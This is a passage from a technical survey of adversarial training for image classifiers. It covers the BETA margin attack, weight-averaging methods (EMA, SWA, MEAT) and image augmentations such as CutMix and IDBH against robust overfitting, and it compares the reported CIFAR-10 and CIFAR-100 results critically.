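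It is sound for the trainer to minimize cross-entropy in place of classification error, because a suitably scaled cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the error. The attacker has no such guarantee when maximizing cross-entropy, because raising an upper bound needn't raise the error itself. Suppose that with ten classes an attacker can produce either of two outcomes. In the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. In the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 in the first and 0.71 in the second, so an attack that maximizes it picks the first, although only the second is a misclassification.

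This can happen even in a simple classifier. Robey and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three class scores, (−*x*₂, −*x*₁, *x*₁). They start from the point (0, −1), which belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it by 0.8 in the ℓ2 norm. The change that maximises cross-entropy leads to (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier still predicts the first class. A diagonal move of the same length gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier predicts the third class instead.

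Their remedy gives the attacker a different target, the margin by which a wrong class *j* beats the correct class *y*:

$$M_j(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)$$

An attack succeeds exactly when one of these margins is positive. The best targeted attack (BETA) runs a separate gradient attack on the margin of each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin. The trainer then lowers the ordinary cross-entropy on that image. The attacker and the trainer now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

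BETA closely resembles MultiTargeted, which also attacks each wrong class in turn, but Robey and colleagues use BETA for training as well as testing. They prove that the largest margin identifies a successful attack for any classifier, linear or not. The proof assumes the attack finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network can't guarantee.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack.

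| Training method | Clean accuracy, best → final | PGD-40, best → final | APGD, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 steps | 83.71% → 83.21% | 45.91% → 39.45% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% → 81.42% | 47.76% → 42.92% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% → 86.67% | 43.94% → 42.56% | 41.44% → 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% → 85.30% | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
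| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% → 81.72% | 49.20% → 48.70% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

With 10 steps, BETA lost 0.2 points of PGD-40 accuracy after its peak, while plain adversarial training lost 6.5. BETA also had higher clean accuracy. With early stopping, however, BETA with 10 steps was no more robust than plain training. Using 20 steps gave the highest robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points.

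The main drawback of training with BETA is the amount of computation it needs. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so a 10-step BETA attack needs about 90 forward and backward passes per image instead of 10, and on CIFAR-100 it would need 990. Robey and colleagues confirm that training with BETA is much slower than with PGD or TRADES. But for testing, BETA took about a fifth of AutoAttack's time and came within 0.17 points of its results on nine published models.

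The APGD results make the evidence less convincing. Plain training lost only 1.7 points under APGD, and its final checkpoint did better under APGD than under PGD-40, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. This suggests an error or a weak setting in one of the tests. The baseline's best accuracy under PGD-10 was also low, at 46.74%, compared with 53.3% for Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18.

Even if BETA removes the decline in robust accuracy, the zero-sum objective may not be its cause. AWP uses cross-entropy for both the attacker and the defender, and it still cut the decline on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ from 8.4 points to 0.7. A fairer test of BETA would compare it with PGD training that uses the same number of passes, and would check that both networks fit their training images equally well.

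## How to average a network's weights during training

Unlike AWP, which changes the gradients that update the network, weight averaging leaves training unchanged. It keeps a second copy of the weights, a running average of their values so far, and only this copy is tested. Three groups applied weight averaging to adversarial training at about the same time in 2020. Gowal and colleagues were one, and the other two published *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020).

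### The exponential moving average

*A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) lists the exponential moving average (EMA) among the most common averaging techniques in machine learning. After every training step, it updates the averaged weights θ′ using the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ is the share of the old average that remains after each step. With τ = 0.999, the newest weights make up 0.1% of the average. Substituting the formula into itself shows what the average contains after *t* steps:

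$$\theta'_t = (1-\tau)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \tau^k\,\theta_{t-k} \;+\; \tau^t\,\theta'_0$$

The coefficients add up to 1, and each is τ times the one for the next newer weights. In a long run, the average age of the weights in the sum is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,(1-\tau)\,\tau^k = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \approx \frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

The average therefore has an effective window of about 1/(1−τ) steps, with no sharp cutoff. About 63% of the average comes from weights inside the window and 37% from older ones, because τ raised to the power 1/(1−τ) is close to 1/*e*.

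With a batch size of 512, one epoch over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 98 steps. The averaging window is 1,000 steps (about 10 epochs) for τ = 0.999 and 133 steps (about 1.4 epochs) for τ = 0.9925.

In adversarial training, the procedure is as follows.

1. Copy the initial weights into θ′.
2. Attack each batch and update θ as usual, without using θ′.
3. After each update, apply the averaging formula to θ′.
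4. After each epoch, attack the held-out images using θ′, and save θ′ if its robust accuracy is the highest so far.

The attack in step 4 has to target the averaged network θ′, because an attack computed for θ would be weaker against θ′ and would make it look more robust than it is.

Averaging reduces random movement in the weights but not steady movement in one direction. If the weights at each step were a fixed point plus independent noise, the EMA would multiply the variance of that noise by (1−τ)/(1+τ), or about 1/2,000 for τ = 0.999. The real reduction is much smaller because the weights change little between steps. If the weights drift by the same amount at every step, the average drifts just as fast and stays about 1/(1−τ) steps behind.

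### Changing the batch size

A decay rate applies to one step, so its effect depends on how many images a step covers. Suppose τ = 0.995 works well with batches of 1,024. With batches of 512, two steps cover the same images, and together they should keep 99.5% of the old average. The new rate must therefore satisfy τ² = 0.995, which gives √0.995, or about 0.9975. Gowal and colleagues made exactly this adjustment for their largest networks. In general,

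$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau_{\text{old}}^{\,B_{\text{new}}/B_{\text{old}}}$$

where *B* is the batch size. A rate of 0.999 at batches of 512 becomes about 0.99975 at batches of 128. The window grows from 1,000 to 4,000 steps but still covers about 10 epochs. Without the adjustment, it would shrink to 2.6 epochs.

### Stochastic weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gives every selected checkpoint the same weight. If the average already contains *n* checkpoints, adding another gives

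$$\theta_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\text{SWA}} + \theta}{n+1}$$

The checkpoints usually come from late in training, for example one per epoch. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) used SWA with a modified learning-rate schedule in semi-supervised training, where only some of the images have labels. They had noticed that large steps in the weights kept changing the network's predictions on test images.

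The two kinds of average differ most in how they treat old weights. The table assumes 100 epochs of averaging with a batch size of 512, one SWA checkpoint per epoch, and an EMA with τ = 0.999.

| | EMA | SWA |
|---|---|---|
| Share from the last 10 epochs | 62% | 10% |
| Share from the first 10 epochs | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average age of the weights | 10 epochs | 50 epochs |

Papers don't use the names of averaging methods consistently. In their work on label noise, Dong and colleagues describe an EMA as one way to implement SWA. In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) give the EMA formula for what they call weight averaging, but later write that this average weights every past model equally. Readers comparing results should therefore check each paper's update rule, where it is given clearly.

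### Batch normalisation, memory and time

Batch normalisation layers rescale the outputs of the layer before them using a mean and a variance. During training, these come from the current batch. At test time, the network uses values recorded during training. Those values were recorded with the current weights θ, and the averaged weights θ′ produce different outputs, so using the recorded values with θ′ can harm accuracy.

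Hu and colleagues handle this by running the training images through the averaged network once more after training and recording new statistics, without changing any weights. Another option is to average the recorded statistics along with the weights. This takes less computation but is approximate, because the mean output of an averaged network does not generally equal the average of the separate networks' mean outputs.

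Recomputing the statistics takes one extra forward pass per image and is only necessary before an evaluation. An epoch of training with PGD-10 needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per image. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, recomputing the statistics adds about 3% to the time of an epoch.

Averaging also needs memory for a second copy of the model, which *EMASAM* (2026) calls a shadow copy. At four bytes per weight, the copy takes about 144 megabytes for WRN-28-10 and 1.1 gigabytes for WRN-70-16. The added computation is negligible, because the averaging formula needs two multiplications per weight, while the forward passes in one training step with PGD-10 and batches of 512 use each weight at least 5,632 times. At test time, the averaged network is as fast as an ordinary one.

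### How much averaging improves robustness

Gowal and colleagues (2020) tested nine decay rates with plain adversarial training on a WRN-28-10. They trained one set of networks on CIFAR-10 alone, in batches of 128, and another with 500,000 external images, in batches of 1,024. The table gives robust accuracy under AA+MT at 8/255 for most of the rates.

| Decay rate τ | Window in steps | CIFAR-10 only | With external images |
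|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | – | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.9925 | 133 | 51.44% | 58.74% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

The reported gains from weight averaging are 1.41 points without external images, at a decay rate of 0.999, and 0.73 points with them, at 0.995. At 0.995, the gain without external images is 1.30 points. Without external images, averaging helped about as much as switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES, which gained 1.11 points.

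The gain without external images is more reliable than the gain with them. Without them, the three longest windows all gave robust accuracy between 52.1% and 52.3%, and ten networks without averaging had a spread of only 0.23 points. With external images, only one rate gained more than half a point, and the two longest windows lowered robust accuracy. Choosing the best of nine rates by test accuracy probably overstates the 0.73-point gain slightly.

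The longest window may have been too long for the run with external images. That run had only 19,500 steps, compared with 78,000 without them, so 1,000 steps covered 5% of it instead of 1.3%. The average therefore lagged further behind after each learning-rate drop. But this can't be the whole explanation, because by the end of the run less than 1% of the average came from before the last drop. Rebuffi and colleagues, who normally used τ = 0.999 with batches of 512, found that averaging did improve robustness with external images.

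Averaging also makes it less important to stop training at exactly the right time. Without it, robust accuracy peaks so briefly that early stopping may miss the best checkpoint. The averaged network's robust accuracy peaked higher and stayed near that peak for about 25 epochs. It also reached about 50% under PGD-40 early in training, while the learning rate was still high, so Gowal and colleagues suggest combining averaging with faster training methods.

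### Separating averaging from distillation

Chen and colleagues combined SWA with distillation. Their network learns from the labels and from two teachers, one trained adversarially and the other normally. The combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points over adversarial training alone. The experiments covered five datasets, both norms and three training methods.

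These gains come from the full method. Chen and colleagues' code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting* (2021), lets users turn averaging and distillation on separately. Dong and colleagues helped separate the two effects by training on CIFAR-10 with and without the components of Chen and colleagues' method and testing with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Training method | Robust accuracy, best → final | Fall |
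|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | Plain | 52.29% → 46.04% | 6.25 |
| WRN-34-10 | Robust teacher | 53.11% → 50.97% | 2.14 |
| WRN-34-10 | Robust teacher, tuned | 54.17% → 53.71% | 0.46 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Plain | 47.35% → 41.42% | 5.93 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Both teachers and SWA | 49.98% → 49.89% | 0.09 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Both teachers and EMA, τ = 0.999 | 49.00% → 48.04% | 0.96 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Both teachers, tuned, and EMA, τ = 0.999 | 49.35% → 49.25% | 0.10 |

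"Tuned" means that Dong and colleagues used validation images to choose how much to soften the robust teacher's predictions and how to mix them with the one-hot labels.

Distillation from a robust teacher removed about two thirds of the fall in robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 without any averaging, and tuning removed most of the rest. The same pattern appeared on VGG-19 and WRN-28-5. Averaging is therefore not necessary to prevent most of the fall, though it may still raise the best robust accuracy. The full combination raised that figure by 2.6 points on ResNet-18, and untuned distillation raised it by 0.8 on WRN-34-10, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of averaging because the networks differ and the combination also includes a second teacher.

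The ResNet-18 results also show that the averaging settings matter. Switching to an EMA with τ = 0.999 brought back a decline of about one point unless the distillation was tuned. The decline was almost the same whether the EMA started at epoch 0 (1.00 points) or epoch 80 (0.96 points). This makes sense because batches of 128 gave a window of only 2.6 epochs, so by epoch 100 less than 0.1% of the average came from before epoch 80 in either case.

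On SVHN, the untuned combination was less successful. It reduced the fall from 8.06 to 1.42 points but raised the peak only from 47.83% to 47.88%. Tuning raised the peak to 50.58% with the same averaging.

### Why averaging alone still overfits

Robust overfitting is a lasting change in the weights, so averaging can only delay it. Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging made a WRN-28-10 more robust, but its robust accuracy still declined after the learning rate dropped. They note that the EMA gradually loses the older weights as training continues.

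Rebuffi and colleagues' schedule left about 133 epochs after the learning-rate cut, or 13 windows at τ = 0.999. According to the window formula, weights from before the cut made up about 0.0002% of the final average. Weights from the first half of the period after the cut, including the most robust ones, made up only 0.15%. The rest came from the second half, late in the decline in robustness.

A longer window would keep more of the robust weights, but it would also keep more weights from before the learning-rate drop, when the network was worse. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the averaged network's accuracy dip just after the drop because the average then mixed very different weights. Averaging every checkpoint from the drop onwards equally avoids this mixture, but each new, more overfitted checkpoint dilutes the good ones. After 133 epochs of averaging, the first 10 would make up only 7.5%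 of the average.

Hu and colleagues measured the decline for several kinds of averaging. They trained WRN-34-10 networks for 120 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best → final | CIFAR-100, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.62% → 41.99% | 22.48% → 16.98% |
| Plain with weight averaging | 52.79% → 49.88% | 28.83% → 25.19% |
| SEAT | 54.82% → 47.95% | 29.70% → 22.08% |
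| Median of past weights | 55.20% → 54.26% | 30.64% → 27.42% |

SEAT, an earlier self-ensemble method that uses an EMA, peaked higher than weight averaging but then lost 6.9 points on CIFAR-10, while weight averaging lost 2.9. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the EMA giving more weight to recent, overfitted networks. This explanation fits the calculation above, but they don't describe the other average clearly, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

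The gains over plain training are also probably overstated. Plain training reached only 45.62% here, while Wu and colleagues reported 52.60% for the same architecture in their AWP experiments. Hu and colleagues' network with weight averaging is only about as robust as that stronger baseline.

### Taking the median instead

The last row of the table is Hu and colleagues' own method, MEAT, which replaces the average with a median. From halfway through training, it collects past versions of the network and takes the median of each weight. Suppose five versions give one weight the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.272, but their median is 0.12, so the extreme value has little effect. Hu and colleagues argue that overfitting produces more of these extreme values, and that averaging reduces their effect but doesn't remove it.

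On CIFAR-10, the median raised the best robust accuracy by 2.4 points over weight averaging and the final robust accuracy by 4.4. It didn't prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points after its peak, compared with 3.6 for weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, combining the median with TRADES reduced the fall in robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 2.29 to 0.13 points and raised the peak from 55.48% to 59.24%.

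MEAT's improvement may come from including networks from a longer period of training, rather than from the median's resistance to extreme values. MEAT doesn't discard old networks, so its final median covers the whole second half of training, while an EMA with a short window covers only the end. Comparing MEAT with a plain average of the same networks would show whether the median itself helps or whether the longer period does.

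The median also gains less when another method has already prevented the decline. With IDBH, an image augmentation for adversarial training, weight averaging went from 55.72% at its best to 55.70% at the end, and the median went from 56.13% to 55.89%, a final difference of only 0.19 points. The median also takes more memory, because one running copy isn't enough to update it exactly. Saving one network per epoch would require storing about 60 by the end of Hu and colleagues' runs.

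### Using the average during training

Other variants feed the average back into training. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* frequently replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Unlike an ordinary EMA, this changes the path the weights take during training.

The averaged network can also act as the teacher. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* uses that network's predictions to soften the labels, so there is no need to train a separate teacher first. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also softens labels with a moving average, but it averages the network's past predictions, as temporal ensembling does, instead of its weights. For CIFAR-10, storing an average prediction for every training image takes 500,000 numbers, far fewer than the 36 million weights of a WRN-28-10.

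*EMASAM* uses the average of the weights to search for flat minima with less computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which resembles AWP, normally needs an extra backward pass to find a change to the weights that raises the loss. *EMASAM* instead moves the current weights further from their average, which takes no extra gradient. This saves time but usually raises the loss less than a step in the gradient's direction would.

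Ordinary averaging fails in single-step training in much the same way as in longer training. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that adding an EMA to FGSM training with a random start improved robustness only slightly and didn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. Late in such a run, nearly all the averaged weights come from a network that has already collapsed. Pan therefore adds training terms that keep the average among weights that are still robust, and uses a separate check to reset the network to that average.

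## Which image augmentation to use and where to apply it

Averaging alone only delays robust overfitting, so researchers also tried image augmentation. This randomly alters the training images each time the network trains on them, which makes them harder to memorise. Cutout and MixUp had failed to beat early stopping in Rice and colleagues' tests, but Rebuffi and colleagues made both work by adding weight averaging. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) later beat early stopping using augmentation without averaging. In both studies, the results depended heavily on the choice of augmentation and its strength.

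### Five common augmentations

Pad-and-Crop is the usual baseline. It adds a 4-pixel border to each side of a 32×32 image, then cuts out a random 32×32 square from the 81 possible crops. This shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Cutout fills a square patch with the dataset's average colour. The patch's centre can be anywhere in the image, so part of the patch may fall outside the image. Neither method changes the label.

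MixUp, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two training images $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their one-hot labels:

$$x' = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad y' = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

The share λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric around 0.5. A small α puts most values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. With α = 1, every value is equally likely, and a larger α favours even blends.

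CutMix mixes labels in the same way but replaces a patch of one image with the matching patch of another:

$$x' = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B$$

The mask *M* is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and λ is the share of the image that comes from $x_A$. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) chooses λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes each side of the patch √(1−λ) times the corresponding side of the image.

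Suppose CutMix pastes a 20×20 patch of a truck image into a 32×32 image of a cat. The patch covers 400 of the 1,024 pixels, or 39%, so the label becomes 61% cat and 39% truck. If the patch's centre is 4 pixels from the left edge, 6 of its 20 columns fall outside the image, so the patch covers 280 pixels and the label should be 73% cat and 27% truck.

RICAP (random image cropping and patching) combines four training images into one (Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara, 2018, *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs*). It picks a random point that divides the new image into four rectangles, then fills each rectangle with a random crop from a different image. Each image's label is weighted by its rectangle's share of the total area. In a 32×32 image, if the point is 20 pixels from the left and 12 from the top, the labels for the top two rectangles get weights of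 23% and 14%, and those for the bottom two get 39% and 23%.

### Augment first, then attack

The attack should come after the augmentation, because altering an attacked image weakens or destroys the perturbation. Cutout would erase the part of the perturbation under the patch. CutMix would paste in a patch whose perturbation PGD had computed for a different image, and MixUp with λ = 0.5 would halve both perturbations. The network would then train against a weaker attack than the one it faces at test time. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both orders, and augmenting first gave significantly better results.

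Each training step therefore goes as follows.

1. Augment the images in the batch, and mix their labels if the method requires it.
2. Attack the augmented images.
3. Compute the loss with the mixed labels.
4. Update the weights, and then their running average.

With TRADES, the loss for an augmented image *x*′ with label *y*′ becomes

$$\ell(f_\theta(x'), y') + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta'), f_\theta(x')\big)$$

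In the cat and truck example, the first term is −0.61 log *p*(cat) − 0.39 log *p*(truck), which is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 61% and truck 39%. The second term doesn't use the mixed label.

Rebuffi and colleagues describe the attack δ′ differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, it maximises the divergence between the predictions with and without the perturbation, as in ordinary TRADES. In the appendix, it maximises the divergence between the attacked prediction and the mixed label *y*′, which is equivalent to maximising cross-entropy with that label. Unlike ordinary TRADES, the appendix version has a useful gradient at δ = 0. Anyone reproducing the results may need to try both.

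### How the augmentations rank

Rebuffi and colleagues compared augmentations on CIFAR-10 by training WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES and weight averaging. The table gives results at 8/255 under AA+MT. "Reduced RandAugment" leaves out three harmful operations, described below.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.74% | – |
| Pad-and-Crop | 54.44% | 84.32% |
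| RandAugment | 55.46% | 86.65% |
| MixUp | 55.62% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% | 86.51% |
| Reduced RandAugment | 56.51% | 86.30% |
| CutMix | 57.50% | 86.22% |
| CutMix with reduced RandAugment | 58.09% | – |

Pad-and-Crop, the simplest method, gives the largest gain, 4.7 points. CutMix adds another 3.06 points and also raises clean accuracy. Cutout and RICAP do better than MixUp but worse than CutMix.

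CutMix's lead over Pad-and-Crop is far larger than the variation between runs. Across ten networks trained with each method, the spread was 0.39 points for Pad-and-Crop and 0.24 for CutMix. MixUp, AutoAugment and RandAugment are too close together to rank. MixUp's margin over the baseline is also uncertain, because the paper's main text gives 0.91 points while the accuracy in the appendix implies 1.18.

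CutMix isn't the best choice for every dataset. On SVHN it raised robust accuracy by only 0.49 points, which Rebuffi and colleagues expected because many SVHN images show several digits and the label refers only to the central one. Flipping SVHN images is also a poor idea because a mirrored digit often isn't a valid digit.

### Mixing rate and patch size

MixUp worked best with α = 0.2, and robust accuracy fell as α increased. At α = 0.2, one image makes up at least 90% of the blend about two thirds of the time. At α = 1.4, the value Rice and colleagues preferred, it does so only about 12% of the time. Weak blending also suits ordinary training on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues found that α values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy and large values caused underfitting.

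Underfitting means that the network can't fit even its training images well. On a plot of test accuracy, robust accuracy stays low, whereas in robust overfitting it reaches a good peak and then falls. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained with MixUp and without weight averaging, an α close to 0 led to overfitting and a large α led to underfitting. The augmentation may therefore be too strong even if robust accuracy never declines. Low clean accuracy, which Rice and colleagues' MixUp network also had, is another warning sign.

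Cutout and CutMix worked best with much stronger settings, at a patch length of about 20 pixels. An earlier version of the study, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), found that 18 pixels worked best for Cutout with or without weight averaging, while the best patch size for CutMix depended on whether averaging was used. Li and Spratling tested Cutout lengths from 4 to 28 pixels on a PreAct ResNet-18 and chose 20.

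A 20-pixel patch covers 39% of the image only if it lies entirely inside the image. With a randomly placed centre, it covers about 28% on average. For their main CutMix results, Rebuffi and colleagues drew the patch's area uniformly at random, which removes the need to tune the patch size.

### AutoAugment and RandAugment

AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to find good combinations of simple operations, such as rotating an image or changing its colours. This search takes a lot of compute, so Rebuffi and colleagues used published combinations, which other researchers had tuned for clean accuracy. RandAugment replaces the search with two settings, the number *N* of randomly chosen operations applied to each image and the strength *M* they all share. Rebuffi and colleagues tried *N* from 1 to 3 and four values of *M*.

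They then tested each RandAugment operation alone. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points of robust accuracy above or below the median operation.

| Operation | Effect on the image | *M* = 3 | *M* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | Reverses every colour value | −6.84 | −5.18 |
| Posterize | Reduces the number of colour levels | −0.59 | −4.20 |
| Solarize | Reverses only the brightest values | −2.15 | +0.49 |
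| Rotate | Turns the image | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| Equalize | Spreads the colour values more evenly | +0.78 | +0.59 |
| Contrast | Changes the contrast | +1.17 | +0.20 |

Removing Invert, Posterize and Solarize raised RandAugment's robust accuracy by 1.05 points. The evidence against Invert is strong, but Solarize did slightly better than the median at the higher strength. These tests used only 1,024 validation images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Adding the reduced RandAugment to CutMix gained 0.59 points over CutMix alone. This gain is more than twice the spread between CutMix runs, but it comes from the best of twelve settings, so the true gain may be smaller.

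In their March 2021 preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues reported that AutoAugment and RandAugment lowered robust accuracy below the Pad-and-Crop baseline. In the published version, both are more than a point above it. RandAugment probably improved because they retuned it for adversarial training, using an implementation in which a low *M* reliably gives weak operations. The original code could apply some operations, such as Posterize, very strongly even at a low *M*.

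The change for AutoAugment is harder to explain. The published version explicitly combines it with Pad-and-Crop, but the preprint doesn't mention this. If the earlier runs left out Pad-and-Crop, that alone could account for the difference, since training without any augmentation lowers the score by 4.7 points. Li and Spratling suspect that a similar mix-up explains other conflicting results, because some papers seem to use the name AutoAugment for only the colour and shape operations, without the cropping, flipping and Cutout that the original method includes.

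### Do useful augmentations preserve local detail?

Strong patching helps, but strong blending hurts. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that this is because augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, the small patterns of colour, edges and texture. A pasted patch keeps these patterns intact except at its border, while MixUp lays one pattern over another. Takahashi and colleagues had similarly argued that blending makes ordinary training needlessly hard because it creates local features that no real image contains.

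CutMix ranking above MixUp fits this explanation, and so does the harm from Posterize, which removes fine shades. Invert fits less well, because it was the most harmful operation even though reversing the colours leaves every edge in place and just as sharp. But Invert also produces colours that rarely occur on real objects, so a better version of the hypothesis may be that small regions of the image should still look natural.

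Diversity is a rival explanation. In the preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each augmentation and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other augmented images. They measured distance with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how similar two images look.

| Augmentation | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another augmented image |
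|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.93% | 0.32% | 3.75% |
| Cutout | 94.15% | 0.22% | 5.63% |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |

Cutout gives higher robust accuracy than MixUp, although its images are almost as close to the training set as MixUp's. Local detail can explain this difference, but diversity, at least as measured here, can't. CutMix images are the furthest from the training set, so diversity alone could explain why CutMix has the highest robust accuracy.

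*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) provides further evidence for diversity. It used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize each lowered robust accuracy when used alone, but including them in RandAugment's pool of operations improved it. An operation's effect on its own is therefore a poor guide to its value in a mixture. Rebuffi and colleagues' gain from removing Invert, Posterize and Solarize together is compatible with this result, because the whole gain could come from removing Invert.

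A more direct test of the local-detail hypothesis would be to paste the same area from a second image either as one large patch or as many tiny ones. The labels and the share of pixels from each image would be the same, but the tiny patches would break up local detail. If the hypothesis is right, training with the tiny patches should give clearly lower robust accuracy.

### Hardness and diversity

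Li and Spratling explain the results with two properties, hardness and diversity. They measure an augmentation's hardness by taking a network that was adversarially trained without augmentation and attacking both the original and the augmented test images with PGD-50:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

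Their reference network had a robust accuracy of 46.93% on the original images. Rotating the images by 15 degrees lowered it to about 30%, which gives a hardness of 1.56. An 11-pixel Cutout patch is about equally hard. They adjusted most of their twelve operations to seven hardness levels, from 1.04 to 3.12, and trained a narrow network, WRN-34-1, with each operation at each level.

As augmentation hardness increased, robust accuracy fell less after its peak. At very low hardness, a few operations improved both final clean and final robust accuracy. Further increases in hardness lowered clean accuracy while robust accuracy kept rising. In a separate test that stacked several augmentations, the hardest combinations lowered both. Li and Spratling attribute this last decline to underfitting, which by then harms accuracy more than reduced overfitting helps it.

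Shifting the image horizontally or vertically didn't follow the pattern, and neither did reducing its colour. At the third hardness level, these operations were no better than no augmentation, even though they made the test images easier to attack. Li and Spratling accept that this is a defect of the hardness measure, which shows how much an augmentation hurts a fixed network, not how hard the images are to learn.

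To study diversity, they kept hardness roughly constant and varied the augmentation in three ways:

- **Type.** Choosing at random from up to ten operations gave less overfitting and higher clean and robust accuracy than using fewer.
- **Position.** Moving the Cutout patch for every image worked much better than always covering the same place.
- **Strength.** Varying the strength around the same average raised clean accuracy for almost all operations, but it clearly improved robustness only for rotation and for the fixed-position versions of Cutout and of a cropping method, Cropshift.

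The number of possible positions helps explain why patching methods do well. A 4×4 patch fits inside a 32×32 image in 841 places, while a rotation by a fixed angle has only two versions, left and right.

Li and Spratling argue that hardness works differently in ordinary training, citing studies as evidence that harder augmentations are better there. But one of those studies, *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), found that the best augmentations balance diversity against closeness to the original data. The two kinds of training may therefore differ less than Li and Spratling suggest. Harder augmentations may help both only up to a point, which adversarial training reaches sooner because it already makes the images harder to fit.

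### Better robustness without averaging

Li and Spratling used these findings to design Cropshift, a more varied form of cropping. It removes a chosen total number of rows and columns from the edges and places the remaining picture at a random position on a black background. With a total of 8, for example, it might remove 3 columns from the left, 1 from the right and 4 rows from the bottom. The remaining 28×28 picture can go in any of 25 positions. With Pad-and-Crop, removing 3 columns from the left always moves the picture 3 pixels to the left.

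Cropshift is part of their full method, Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH), which applies up to four changes to each image:

1. Flip it horizontally, with a probability of one half.
2. Crop and move it with Cropshift.
3. Apply one random colour or shape operation, such as changing the brightness or rotating.
4. Erase a random rectangle.

For each of two networks on CIFAR-10, they searched 80 combinations of settings for the one with the highest robust accuracy. The table shows results under AutoAttack without weight averaging, as means of three runs. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength.

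| Augmentation | PreAct ResNet-18, best → final | Final clean accuracy | WRN-34-1, best → final | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and Pad-and-Crop | 48.21% → 42.46% | 83.99% | 45.11% → 43.84% | 78.96% |
| Cutout | 49.18% → 47.75% | 84.14% | 45.22% → 44.43% | 78.41% |
| CutMix | 49.73% → 48.09% | 81.51% | 45.10% → 44.49% | 75.52% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% → 48.71% | 84.04% | 42.62% → 43.28% | 74.93% |
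| TrivialAugment | 48.83% → 48.62% | 82.26% | 42.06% → 41.92% | 73.37% |
| IDBH | 50.74% → 49.99% | 84.92% | 46.15% → 45.65% | 79.20% |

On the PreAct ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of IDBH's final checkpoint was 1.78 points higher than that of the baseline's best checkpoint, so augmentation alone did better than early stopping. The standard deviations were 0.25 and 0.57 points respectively, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead on WRN-34-1 was smaller, at 0.54 points. Replacing Cropshift with Pad-and-Crop lowered IDBH's final robust accuracy on the PreAct ResNet-18 by 0.74 points, so most of the improvement comes from the rest of the method.

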